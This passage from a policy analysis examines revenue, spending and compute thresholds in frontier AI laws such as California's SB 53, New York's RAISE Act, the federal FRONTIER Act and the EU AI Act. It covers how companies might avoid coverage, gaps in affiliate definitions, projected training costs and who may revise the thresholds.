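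Small developers face less risk of fines. New York, like California, reserves its heaviest duties and the related civil enforcement for large frontier developers, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a maximum California fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Bad publicity or a shareholder lawsuit could cost much more. Chilson expected lawyers to use the required board briefings on whistleblower reports as evidence that directors had known of a problem.

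### Firms that stay small on purpose

Size limits may also impose a cost on companies that never have to comply, if they hold back their growth to stay exempt. Economists have found this effect in other fields. Chilson mentions the best-known case, France's 50-employee threshold.

In the 1990s and 2000s, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and take on other duties towards its staff. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found many more firms with just under 50 employees than the numbers of smaller and larger firms would suggest. They compared this pattern with a model of how large each firm would have grown without the rules, and inferred how costly the rules must have been for firms to avoid them. They estimated that the cost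 to firms was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and that the economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

The American evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made listed companies assess their internal financial controls and have auditors check them. Regulators repeatedly postponed this duty for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies that had a reason to stay below the limit with similar companies that did not. Those with a reason to stay small invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. They also reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, all of which helped keep the value of their public shares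 down.

Some companies respond to size limits by investing less, which would be a serious drawback in a law meant to protect startups.

### Why $500 million is a different kind of limit

A frontier developer near SB 53's threshold has much less to gain from staying small. Suppose the full duties cost $2 million a year and the company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after paying its other costs. Holding sales at $500 million would then pay off only if they would otherwise have been less than $504 million. If the duties cost $10 million, that figure would rise to $520 million. A company that expected $600 million in sales and held them at $500 million would give up $50 million in profit to save $10 million in compliance costs.

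The speed of growth also matters. A French manufacturer can stay at 49 employees for years without alarming its owners, but investors in a frontier laboratory expect sales to multiply. Deliberately keeping revenue flat for a year could cost the laboratory far more in its next funding round than any safety framework would. Anthropic's run rate doubled about every three months for much of 2025 and, according to Transformer, had passed $47 billion by May 2026. A company growing at even a fraction of this pace would find it hard to stay just below $500 million.

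The French estimate of lost GDP does not apply here, because it reflects rules that affected very many firms, while only a handful of frontier developers are likely to be near $500 million in any year.

The Sarbanes-Oxley findings are more relevant to a spending threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with enough revenue could put off yearly audits by keeping its AI spending below $1 billion over three years, which would mean doing less research. The saving would be small compared with the budget, so a laboratory trying to catch up with OpenAI seems unlikely to do this, though a company that cared less about AI might.

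The jump in duties is probably largest for big companies in other industries. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that trained its first model above 10^26 operations would take on all of California's duties at once, while a startup doing the same would take on only the basic ones. Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million and thinks SB 53 slightly discourages them from building frontier models. But he expects nearly all of them to license models from other developers anyway because it is cheaper, so the law may change very few decisions.

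### Alternatives to a full exemption

A legislature can reduce threshold effects by making the jump in duties smaller. The tiers in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do this because a developer that reaches the upper tier already has a process for transparency reports and incidents. SB 53's jump is still fairly large because its lower tier requires so little about safety. A middle tier could require a short framework and a summary of test results, and leave the quarterly risk summaries and internal reporting channel for larger companies.

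Grace periods ease the rush to comply just after a developer crosses a threshold. In Illinois, audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Ninety days may be enough to write a framework but seems short for finding an auditor in such a small profession.

Because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, it gives companies an accidental grace period. A company that passes $500 million in February gets about ten months, while one that passes it in December gets only a few weeks. A fixed period of, say, six months would treat them alike. Much longer periods would not suit AI. Since 2020, France has applied many of its size-based duties only after a firm has been above the limit for five years in a row, and a laboratory growing like Anthropic could become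 one of the world's largest companies in that time.

The EU gives small developers simpler duties instead of exempting them by revenue. The Code's safety chapter says that simplified compliance "should be possible as proportionate" for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, the next size up. For example, they may be excused from some reporting commitments. The European Commission says its changes to the AI Act would also extend simplified technical documentation to small mid-caps.

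This approach keeps the duties that depend on how dangerous the model is and reduces the paperwork, but the saving may be modest. The Future Society estimates that documentation and quality management make up about a quarter of the compliance cost for a model trained with 10^26 operations, so a small developer would still pay for most of the rest. The chapter is also vague about which commitments a small company can skip.

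The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise also has a gap. It covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. An independent laboratory with 100 researchers, no sales and several billion euros in the bank could therefore qualify, even though it could easily afford the full paperwork. Under the EU's approach, it would still have to assess its models.

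Somebody other than the small developer could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues discuss industry-wide levies and regulator-run funds as ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They don't recommend a particular model, but either could also subsidise audits for small laboratories. They warn that a startup unable to undergo even a basic audit might abandon a product launch, and mention letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. Such exemptions would suit unusual cases better than a fixed threshold, but small companies would have to persuade an official before they knew what the law required.

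### Whether a threshold has slowed any developer

There seems to be no public evidence that a revenue, spending or compute threshold has slowed a frontier developer. Brookings reports that some observers worry about companies staying just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, but it names no company that has done so. It also reports that some venture investors fear indirect costs if customers and funders start to expect safety documents from exempt companies. Those costs could be real, but a revenue threshold cannot prevent them.

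The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because there has been little time for any to appear. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law takes effect a year later. New York's original test, based on training costs, never came into force, so nobody can compare companies' behaviour under it with their behaviour under the revenue test that replaced it.

The method used in France will probably never work for frontier AI developers, because it needs enough firms to show an unusual cluster below the limit. Three developers with revenue between $450 million and $500 million could easily be a coincidence. Evidence about individual decisions would be more convincing. Board papers might show that a laboratory postponed a training run to avoid the duties, or turned down a large contract in December that it would have accepted in January. Flat revenue for a year while customers were asking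 for more would also be suspicious, although a chip shortage could produce the same pattern.

Companies that have recently crossed the threshold could provide better cost figures than a chatbot. They could report how many staff they assigned to the new duties, what they paid for outside testing and whether compliance delayed a model release. A regulator would need to separate these costs from those of work the company had already planned, and to check the answers against the company's records, since a company that dislikes the law has a reason to exaggerate.

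## Avoidance, loopholes and the choice of jurisdiction

A company may be able to stay below a threshold while building the same models by dividing itself into several companies, moving its spending onto a partner's books or waiting for the next measuring period. So far, people fear this kind of avoidance but have not documented it. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought developers might try it but named none that had. The real example in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is a cost figure that DeepSeek published, which did not involve a legal threshold.

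### Which companies count as one

SB 53's affiliate clause stops a large group from avoiding the revenue test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers control held "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words.

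Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate leaves out direct control. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an affiliate is an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or is linked to it through an intermediary in one of two other ways. This includes a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and sold nothing could therefore stay in the lowest tier even if its direct parent had $40 billion in sales. A group could get the same result by dissolving its holding company.

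The omission of direct ownership looks like a drafting mistake. The June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives has the same wording, so the sponsors kept it when they rewrote the thresholds. A court might include direct ownership anyway, because excluding it makes little sense. But the definition helps determine who owes penalties of up to $1 million a day, and courts can be reluctant to read such a provision broadly against a defendant. Congress could fix the omission by adding "directly or".

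None of these texts defines "control". One FTC definition includes holding 50 percent or more of a company's voting securities, so two companies that each own half of a third company both control it. A broader federal rule, in eCFR's *Affiliate*, includes the power to control another company, even if nobody uses it, and lists shared management and shared facilities among the signs of control. The table compares the clauses with a simple voting test.

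| Arrangement | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, read literally | 50 percent voting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent owns the laboratory outright | Parent counts | Parent does not count | Parent counts |
| Parent owns a holding company that owns the laboratory | Parent counts | Parent counts | Parent counts |
| One person directly owns most of the laboratory and another company | Other company counts | Unclear | Other company counts |
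| Investor directly holds 40 percent of the votes and supplies the computing | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Investor does not count | Investor does not count |

The last row matters because frontier laboratories often rely on large investors that own less than half of the company. A broad definition of "affiliate" could include such an investor if the laboratory could not operate without the investor's data centres. That would make the test harder to avoid but harder to apply, since a startup might not know whether its cloud supplier's revenue counted as its own.

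Affiliates count only in the financial tests. SB 53 adds up a group's revenue but measures training compute for each "person", which it does not define. If one subsidiary pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its sister company applies another 6 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Each company could still argue that it is not a frontier developer because it used only half of them. New York's version addresses this by including a "group of persons acting in concert" in its definition of a person.

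### Could courts look through the structure?

Ball and Ramakrishnan named four existing legal tools for dealing with developers that divide their spending among several companies:

- Veil piercing allows a court to disregard a company's separate legal existence, usually because its owners have abused it.
- Substantive consolidation allows a bankruptcy court to pool the assets and debts of related companies.
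- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats several companies as one employer if they operate as a single business.
- Common control tests in banking regulation treat companies under the same control as linked.

They expected these tools to work even better in AI, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier and a bad-faith attempt to hide would be obvious.

Veil piercing works well against a large laboratory that suddenly splits into five companies with the same managers. It works less well when two independent companies share the work for ordinary commercial reasons, because a court would find no sham. It also requires a lawsuit, while an affiliate clause applies automatically. A company can also be well known without its accounts being public. Safe Superintelligence is plainly a frontier laboratory, but outsiders cannot tell whether it spends $1 billion a year.

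Ownership records could help regulators notice when a company has wrongly left out an affiliate's revenue. Like New York's law, the FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to disclose their main owners, including, for privately held companies, anyone who owned 5 percent or more in the past five years. The federal bill would impose a fine of $10,000 a day for not filing, ten times New York's figure. But only large developers have to file, so a company that left out an affiliate's revenue and concluded that it was not large would never file the statement that might reveal the mistake. Legislators could fix this by requiring the statement from every frontier developer.

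### Revenue and spending the tests may miss

Counting only AI revenue gives a company some discretion over how much of a product's price to attribute to AI. Suppose 10 million people pay $30 a month for office software that includes an AI model, for a total of $3.6 billion a year. If the company attributes 10 percent of the price to AI, its AI revenue is $360 million, below the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's 2026 framework. At 20 percent, it is $720 million. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting all revenue. A legislature that preferred to count only AI revenue could count the product's full price unless the company shows that a smaller share is for AI.

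Even "gross revenues" can be ambiguous. If customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a laboratory's model and the cloud company keeps a fifth, the laboratory may record either $600 million or $480 million, depending on which of them counts as the seller. SB 53's threshold falls between the two. The law also does not specify whether sales between affiliates count. If a laboratory sells $200 million of services to a sister company, which then sells $350 million to the public, the group's revenue is $550 million with the internal sales included and $350 million without them. Including them could put the laboratory over the threshold.

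Companies can keep spending out of their accounts more easily than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on both equipment and research, however a company records it, but only if the company has "paid or incurred" the cost. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million of its own money over three years, and a minority shareholder lets it use $900 million worth of computing for free. The laboratory has used $1.5 billion of resources, but only $600 million may count, and the shareholder's costs don't count unless it is an affiliate. If the laboratory pays for the computing with shares, the cost should count because the laboratory has given up something of value, but the bill does not explain how to value shares in a private company.

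A spending test could use market prices to value the computing a partner supplies, as SB 1047 did for training costs. A company would then have little to gain by changing who pays for the computing.

A large company might also pay someone else to train its model. Neil Chilson warned in *More on SB 53* that size thresholds can favour large buyers that outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt companies. For example, an airline with $20 billion in revenue might pay an independent laboratory $150 million to train a frontier model. If the laboratory has little other income, it stays in SB 53's lower tier. The airline could argue that it did not train the model. However, the law also covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which might include commissioning one. A clause treating the commissioning company as a developer would remove the doubt.

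### Gaps between measurements

Because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer that earns $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2028. It could release several frontier models in 2027 without publishing a safety framework.

The FRONTIER Act's monthly test would usually cover such a company sooner. If the company spent $300 million in 2026 and then $200 million a month, its total would pass $1 billion in April 2027. Assuming the bill had been law for long enough, the company would count as large from 1 May and would have to publish its framework by the end of July. SB 53 would not class it as large until five months after that deadline.

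Monthly measurement also makes delay less useful. A company with $490 million in revenue for the year by December could postpone a $20 million contract until January and stay in California's lower tier for another year. Under a rolling test, postponing a sale or a payment by a month can delay the new duties by only about a month.

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act deals clearly with a change of ownership. Suppose a group with $10 billion in revenue sells its laboratory in December to a buyer with little revenue. Whether the laboratory counts as large in January depends on whether "its affiliates" means its current affiliates or last year's, which neither text specifies. Legislators could include anyone who was an affiliate at any time in the measuring period.

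### Seven principles for counting cost and compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* addresses similar problems for tests based on a model's cost or training compute. It recommends that rules should:

1. count all the technical costs and compute that a developer uses on a project;
2. exclude what other people spent on resources that are free and open to everyone;
3. exclude work done only to reduce risks to society;
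4. allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available;
5. require an itemised report that someone can audit;
6. set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rule;
7. update the thresholds and counting standards regularly.

The first principle prevents a developer from counting only the final training run. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but that figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs it used to improve V3. The full cost is hard to define because DeepSeek also built R1 on an early version of V3. Adding the whole cost of each model to the other's would count some work twice.

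The paper contrasts its approach with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would leave repeated computations and abandoned branches of a project out of the compute count. Those guidelines are simpler to follow, but they let a developer lower its count by classifying more of its work as abandoned.

A test of total company spending avoids much of this, since nobody has to assign each experiment to a model, but it still needs a definition of cost. The paper leaves out human labour and hardware purchases, two of a laboratory's largest expenses, whereas the FRONTIER Act probably includes both. A laboratory could therefore be well above $1 billion under the Act's definition and well below it under the paper's.

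The FRONTIER Act also conflicts with the third principle, because it expressly counts spending on security and evaluation. A company that had spent $985 million could become a large developer by spending another $20 million on safety tests. This gives companies a reason to avoid such tests, but only if they are very close to the threshold. Excluding safety work would create a bigger problem, because a lot of training makes a model both safer and more useful, and developers would have a reason to call it safety work. The paper would require developers to justify each exclusion, but counting everything seems simpler for a company-wide test.

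The sixth principle is probably the most useful for legislators. A developer can cut its costs without cutting its compute by replacing expensive human-written data with model-generated data. It gains little from this if exceeding either the cost or the compute threshold triggers the rule. The same reasoning favours Anthropic's 2026 framework, which covers developers that exceed either the revenue or the spending threshold, over the FRONTIER Act, which requires them to exceed both.

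### Who answers for a model built on another model

Chilson argued that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can avoid being a large frontier developer under SB 53 by licensing someone else's model and customising it. One of his readers disagreed, because the law's compute count includes "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning. Chilson's reading seems better, because even if the customised model counts as a frontier model, the customer did not supply most of the compute. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model with enough compute but does not specify who must have supplied all of that compute.

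If the customer has no duties, the original developer might be responsible for the customer's changes. Chilson worried that SB 53 could require a developer to update its transparency report after an unrelated company altered its model, even if the developer didn't know about the change. That reading is possible but not the most natural one, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. He suggested adding a sentence to exclude changes by unaffiliated companies, which would do no harm.

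The FRONTIER Act is more practical. Its definition of a substantial modification includes releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The original developer must therefore publish a report when it lets others alter the model, but it does not have to follow every altered copy afterwards.

Distillation is harder to deal with because the new model may share no weights with the old one. New York deleted its distillation clause in 2026, but the FRONTIER Act includes one for emergency orders. An order would automatically apply to modified versions of the model it names and to later models trained "in substantial part" on that model's outputs. The act does not use this language to decide who is a frontier developer, so a company that distilled a strong model cheaply would have no ordinary duties, but an order against the original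 could extend to its product.

The distilling company might not have to obey the order. The order binds the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An independent company that had downloaded the model before the order might be none of these, even though the order covered its model.

*Practical Principles* offers a compromise on which costs to count. A developer would include the cost of a teacher model it trained itself and of any outputs it bought, but not the cost of an open model it downloaded for free. A company that paid $5 million for a rival's outputs would count only the $5 million, however much the rival had spent. To stop developers from excluding their own costs by publishing half-finished work, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months.

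Another gap arises when a company buys a finished model outright. The first version of the RAISE Act passed the seller's duties to the buyer. The final version requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when a model changes owners, but a buyer that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, so this requirement does not apply to it.

### State borders and foreign developers

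Moving offices would not help a developer much in avoiding these laws. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a company in Texas with customers in New York is covered. California's SB 53 has no similar clause and does not mention where a developer is based. A company could avoid New York's law by keeping its model out of the state, but it would lose a very large market to escape duties that California imposes anyway.

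A developer could not escape the revenue test by earning its money abroad. Neither state limits the test to American sales, so a frontier developer that earned $600 million in Europe and nothing in the United States would still count as large. Enforcement is harder, because a state has little power over a company with no staff, property or customers there.

The FRONTIER Act may be more generous to foreign companies than to American ones. It counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. Chips from an American supplier would probably count, but a French laboratory could argue that the salaries it pays in Paris do not. An American competitor with the same budget would have a weaker argument.

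Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without dealing with its developer. If a Chinese company trained such a model with more than 10^26 operations and had enough revenue, SB 53's definitions would cover the company, but California would struggle to make it publish anything. An American company that downloaded and customised the model would have no duties of its own, so nobody within the state's reach would have to report on the model's risks. A legislature could place a few duties on the first large American company to offer such a model commercially, much as importers answer for some foreign products, though none of these laws does so.

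States with identically worded laws could still disagree about whether to count synthetic data or restarted runs. New York is better placed to answer such questions early because its new office can issue regulations to implement the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. If New York defined "control" by regulation and California left it to the courts, the same $500 million test could cover different companies in each state.

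### What preemption would change

The FRONTIER Act would remove most of these differences. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits, or transparency about catastrophic risk. A state could argue that the word "new" spares its existing law, but the ban on enforcement and the sponsors' stated aim of replacing SB 53 both weaken that argument.

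The ban would protect far more companies than the act regulates, because it covers any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum for compute, revenue or spending. States could not impose these duties on a laboratory that fell outside the federal definitions, such as one with a cheap distilled model or one whose parent owned it directly. A gap in one state's definition now affects only that state's law, and another state can write a better definition, but a gap in the federal definition would affect the whole country until Congress or the courts fixed it.

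Some differences would remain. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue over violations, so enforcement of the same rules might vary from state to state. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California could probably still require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A company might then count as large under California's employment rules but not under the federal safety rules.

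Even without federal preemption, California and New York allow their agencies to accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least roughly as strict as their own, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Accepting a federal standard reduces duplicate paperwork but does not change which developers each state treats as large.

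## Whether the thresholds keep up with costs and revenues

Even a carefully drafted threshold goes out of date. Fixed thresholds cover more companies over time because cheaper computing lets more of them afford a training run above the set number of operations, and AI sales are growing fast enough to put more of them above the revenue figure. Better training methods reduce coverage, because developers can then build an equally capable model with fewer operations and less money.

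### What a run at each threshold costs

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. A large training run might use 40 percent of that, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour per chip. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, and a run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth as much.

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2.25 times as many operations a second but costs more to rent. The table assumes a rental price of $4 an hour and the same 40 percent.

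| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost of 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers, $2 an hour | 69 million | $139 million | $14 million |
| B200, 16-bit numbers, $4 an hour | 31 million | $123 million | $12 million |
| B200, 8-bit numbers, $4 an hour | 15 million | $62 million | $6 million |

At these prices, the newer chip alone saves little, and most of the saving comes from less precise arithmetic. A B200 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers can do much of their training with 8-bit numbers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so a cheaper 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

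The rental price is the weakest part of the calculation because it depends on contract length and chip scarcity. At $6 an hour, the B200 figures would be 50% higher. But the range of $62 million to $123 million is close to the $55 million to $110 million implied by Dario Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these figures includes salaries, experiments or failed runs.

A mid-sized startup might have raised $100 million and be willing to spend $20 million of it on its largest run. It can already afford 10^25 operations, and could afford 10^26 once the price falls by a factor of three to six. If the price of an operation halves every two years, this will happen between early 2030 and early 2032. If it halves every three years, this will happen between late 2031 and late 2034. A smaller startup with $5 million for its largest run could reach 10^25 between mid-2027 and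 mid-2029 if the price halves every two years.

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations still exempts most startups because reaching it costs too much, and it may continue to do so until about 2030. The cost of reaching 10^25 operations is mostly no longer high enough to exempt them.

### Sacks's objection to 10^25

This is roughly David Sacks's complaint about the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. In an October 2026 post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. At the end of November, according to EconoTimes, he added that 10^25 was about 100 times below the leading models and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

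He is right that the compute threshold will cover many more models. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, up from about 30 by 2027. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has historically grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the number of models above 10^25 would pass 200 around the middle of 2028. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, about 18 months before it expected a similar number above 10^26.

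Even so, 200 models would involve far fewer companies than most of Silicon Valley. The 33 models came from 12 developers, and at the same ratio 200 would come from about 70, many of them outside the United States. Epoch AI's projection leaves out obscure models, so the true number will be higher, perhaps much higher once a training run costs only a few million dollars. But most startups build on other companies' models and will have no reason to train a general-purpose model from scratch, however cheap that becomes.

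Sacks's comparison with the leading models is also weaker than it seems. A training run of a little over 10^25 operations is about the size of the original GPT-4's, which was at the frontier in 2023. A run of that size today produces a much better model, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably used about that much compute.

### How long the money tests hold

Sacks's objection is much weaker against Anthropic's full proposal than against its compute threshold alone, because the rules in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cover only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* judged that the combined test would capture a small number of companies. A startup that spends $10 million on a run of 10^25 operations and sells $40 million of services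 would have no duties under this test.

The bill may differ from the framework on this point. Rijo described a two-tier draft, whose authorship he could not confirm, in which the revenue test applies only to the upper tier. If Sacks had read that text, his complaint about startups would be fair, because any startup that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations would have the lower tier's duties. Anthropic could address the complaint by applying the revenue and spending tests to both tiers.

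Thresholds set in dollars also become outdated. OpenAI's revenue doubled in about eight months to August 2026, a pace that would nearly triple it in a year. The table shows the first calendar year in which a smaller company would pass $500 million if its AI revenue grew at about that rate or at slower rates.

| AI revenue in 2026 | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2033 | 2031 |
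| $20 million | 2031 | 2029 |
| $100 million | 2029 | 2028 |

At the 2026 pace of growth, the revenue test would exempt a very successful startup for two to five years. Most startups will grow much more slowly, and their exemption has no obvious end. The few that grow this fast will lose the exemption when their sales reach $500 million, which is a reasonable point to lose it.

Anthropic's framework would adjust the revenue threshold for inflation, but not the spending threshold. The adjustment hardly matters, because five years of 3 percent inflation would raise the revenue threshold only from $500 million to about $580 million, and a company whose sales triple every year would grow by that much in about seven weeks.

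The kind of company the threshold covers changes more than the threshold's real value does. California settled on $500 million in September 2025, which was about a fourteenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue the following month. By August 2026, it was less than a hundredth. The threshold used to cover only companies near the top of the industry, but it now covers moderately successful ones as well.

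Established software companies are the most likely to come under Anthropic's framework over time. Many have sales far above $500 million but little revenue that clearly comes from AI. As they build AI into their ordinary products, more of those sales will count as AI revenue, and they can easily afford a $10 million training run. Even if most of them keep licensing models from others, the framework could cover much of Silicon Valley in the 2030s, as Sacks predicted, but it would cover large companies rather than startups.

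The FRONTIER Act's revenue condition will lose its effect sooner, since it requires only $50 million over three years. A startup with $5 million in revenue and $50 million in AI spending in 2026, both tripling every year, would meet the revenue condition in 2028 and the $1 billion spending condition in 2029. If both doubled every year instead, it would meet them in 2029 and 2030. In either case, the company's main duties would begin only when it met the spending condition.

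### When a dangerous model costs very little

Better methods cause the opposite error, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 may already be an example. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26.

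The next table follows one level of ability, that of a model that takes 10^26 operations and $100 million to train in 2026. In the table, the operations needed fall by a factor of three every year, and the price of each operation halves every two years. Both rates are guesses, though not extreme ones.

| Year | Operations needed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $24 million |
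| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.3 million |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $300,000 |

The compute needed to train a model of this ability falls below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations almost at once and below Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 after about two years. The lower threshold therefore extends coverage by roughly two years, but only for developers that also meet a revenue or spending threshold. By 2029, a company could train the model for less than many startups pay in rent, and its accounts would look like those of thousands of other companies.

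Lowering the compute threshold would not bring this company under the rules if it also had to meet a revenue or spending threshold. A legislature could not sensibly lower those thresholds far enough to cover it, because a $1 million spending threshold would cover almost every company that does anything with AI. Company size is therefore a useful way to find dangerous models only while those models are expensive to develop.

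The ability in the table may become less dangerous over time. Heim and Koessler's reasons for raising a compute threshold include society's capacity to withstand attacks and evidence that models above the threshold pose little risk. If, by 2029, software companies have fixed most of the weaknesses that a 2026 model could find, a copy of that model will do less damage then. Biological defences take longer to improve. Anthropic devotes the second half of its June framework to these defences, which would help "wherever the capability originates", but warns that measures such as disease surveillance and stockpiles take years to build.

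More efficient training can justify either lowering or raising a compute threshold. The threshold might need to fall because dangerous models can be trained with less compute, but it would also cover more small developers unless it were raised. Heim and Koessler give both arguments and do not think the right direction is obvious.

### Who may change the thresholds

Since nobody knows which error will prove worse, a law needs some way of correcting both. The arrangements differ a good deal.

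| Arrangement | Who can change the thresholds | If the rule covers too many developers | If the rule misses dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | New law needed | New law needed |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Official can raise any threshold | New law needed |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for compute | Commission can raise the threshold | Commission can lower it or designate a model |
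| Anthropic, June 2026 | An agency reviews the criteria yearly; its power to change them is unclear | Depends on that power | Depends on that power; a later capability test might help |

**California** can correct any error in its thresholds, but slowly. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 53 as "designed to evolve" because the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but cautions that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace. If legislators enacted the first recommendations in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, according to the table above, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen by two thirds or more.

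Orrick's main concern is scope creep, meaning that companies the law doesn't cover today may be covered later. That problem is also easier to bring to the legislature, because companies about to be covered will ask for relief, while people at risk from a cheap model the law doesn't cover may not know the model exists.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise a threshold without a new law, but not lower one. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary must consider inflation, the cost of training, and advances in algorithms and hardware, some of which could justify a lower threshold. For example, if better algorithms made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, the criteria would favour lowering the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only leave it in place.

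The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. A new figure takes effect no sooner than 180 days after its final publication. The official can also act between reviews, but one who acted only at reviews could leave a threshold unchanged for two and a half years. In that time, the largest training runs would grow about 30-fold at their historical rate. Correction would then be slow even for the kind of error the act can correct.

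It is less clear whether the official could reverse a mistaken increase. The act allows increases to the amounts "specified" in its definitions, so a later regulation could probably lower a threshold as long as it stayed above the original figure. The official could also use this power to correct the misprint in the bill's compute threshold, since going from 260 to 10^26 is an increase.

Preemption makes the one-way power more serious because states could not fill the gaps. Hashim made a similar criticism of Anthropic's October draft, which would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also displace state laws, stronger rules would have to come from Congress. Hashim quoted Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, who thought a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a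 federal regime "that can evolve in time".

The European Commission has the most useful power of the four. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself through a delegated act, and that improvements in algorithms and hardware efficiency are listed as grounds for doing so. It can raise or lower the compute threshold, and it can designate a single dangerous model without changing the threshold for everyone. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of the developer's revenue or spending, so a small company's cheap model can be fully subject to them.

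The Center for Data Innovation also approves of the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced models of its time and so adjusts without being amended. This keeps the category small by excluding harmless models that have fallen behind, but it can also exclude dangerous ones. A model as capable as the best of 2026 may no longer meet the definition in 2029, even though it is just as able to help someone make a weapon.

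Anthropic's framework calls for a review at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia, government and civil society. It does not specify whether the agency could then change the criteria or only report on them. It says rulemaking might help keep guidance up to date, and calls for safeguards against "overbroad discretion". If the agency could only report, the country would be in roughly the same position as California.

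The capability test that Anthropic suggests for later would address the fall in compute, since it would identify a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it. But the framework presents the test as an alternative to selecting models by training cost, and doesn't propose dropping the revenue and spending thresholds. If those thresholds stayed, the company with the $1.3 million model would be exempt even if every test showed that its model had dangerous capabilities.

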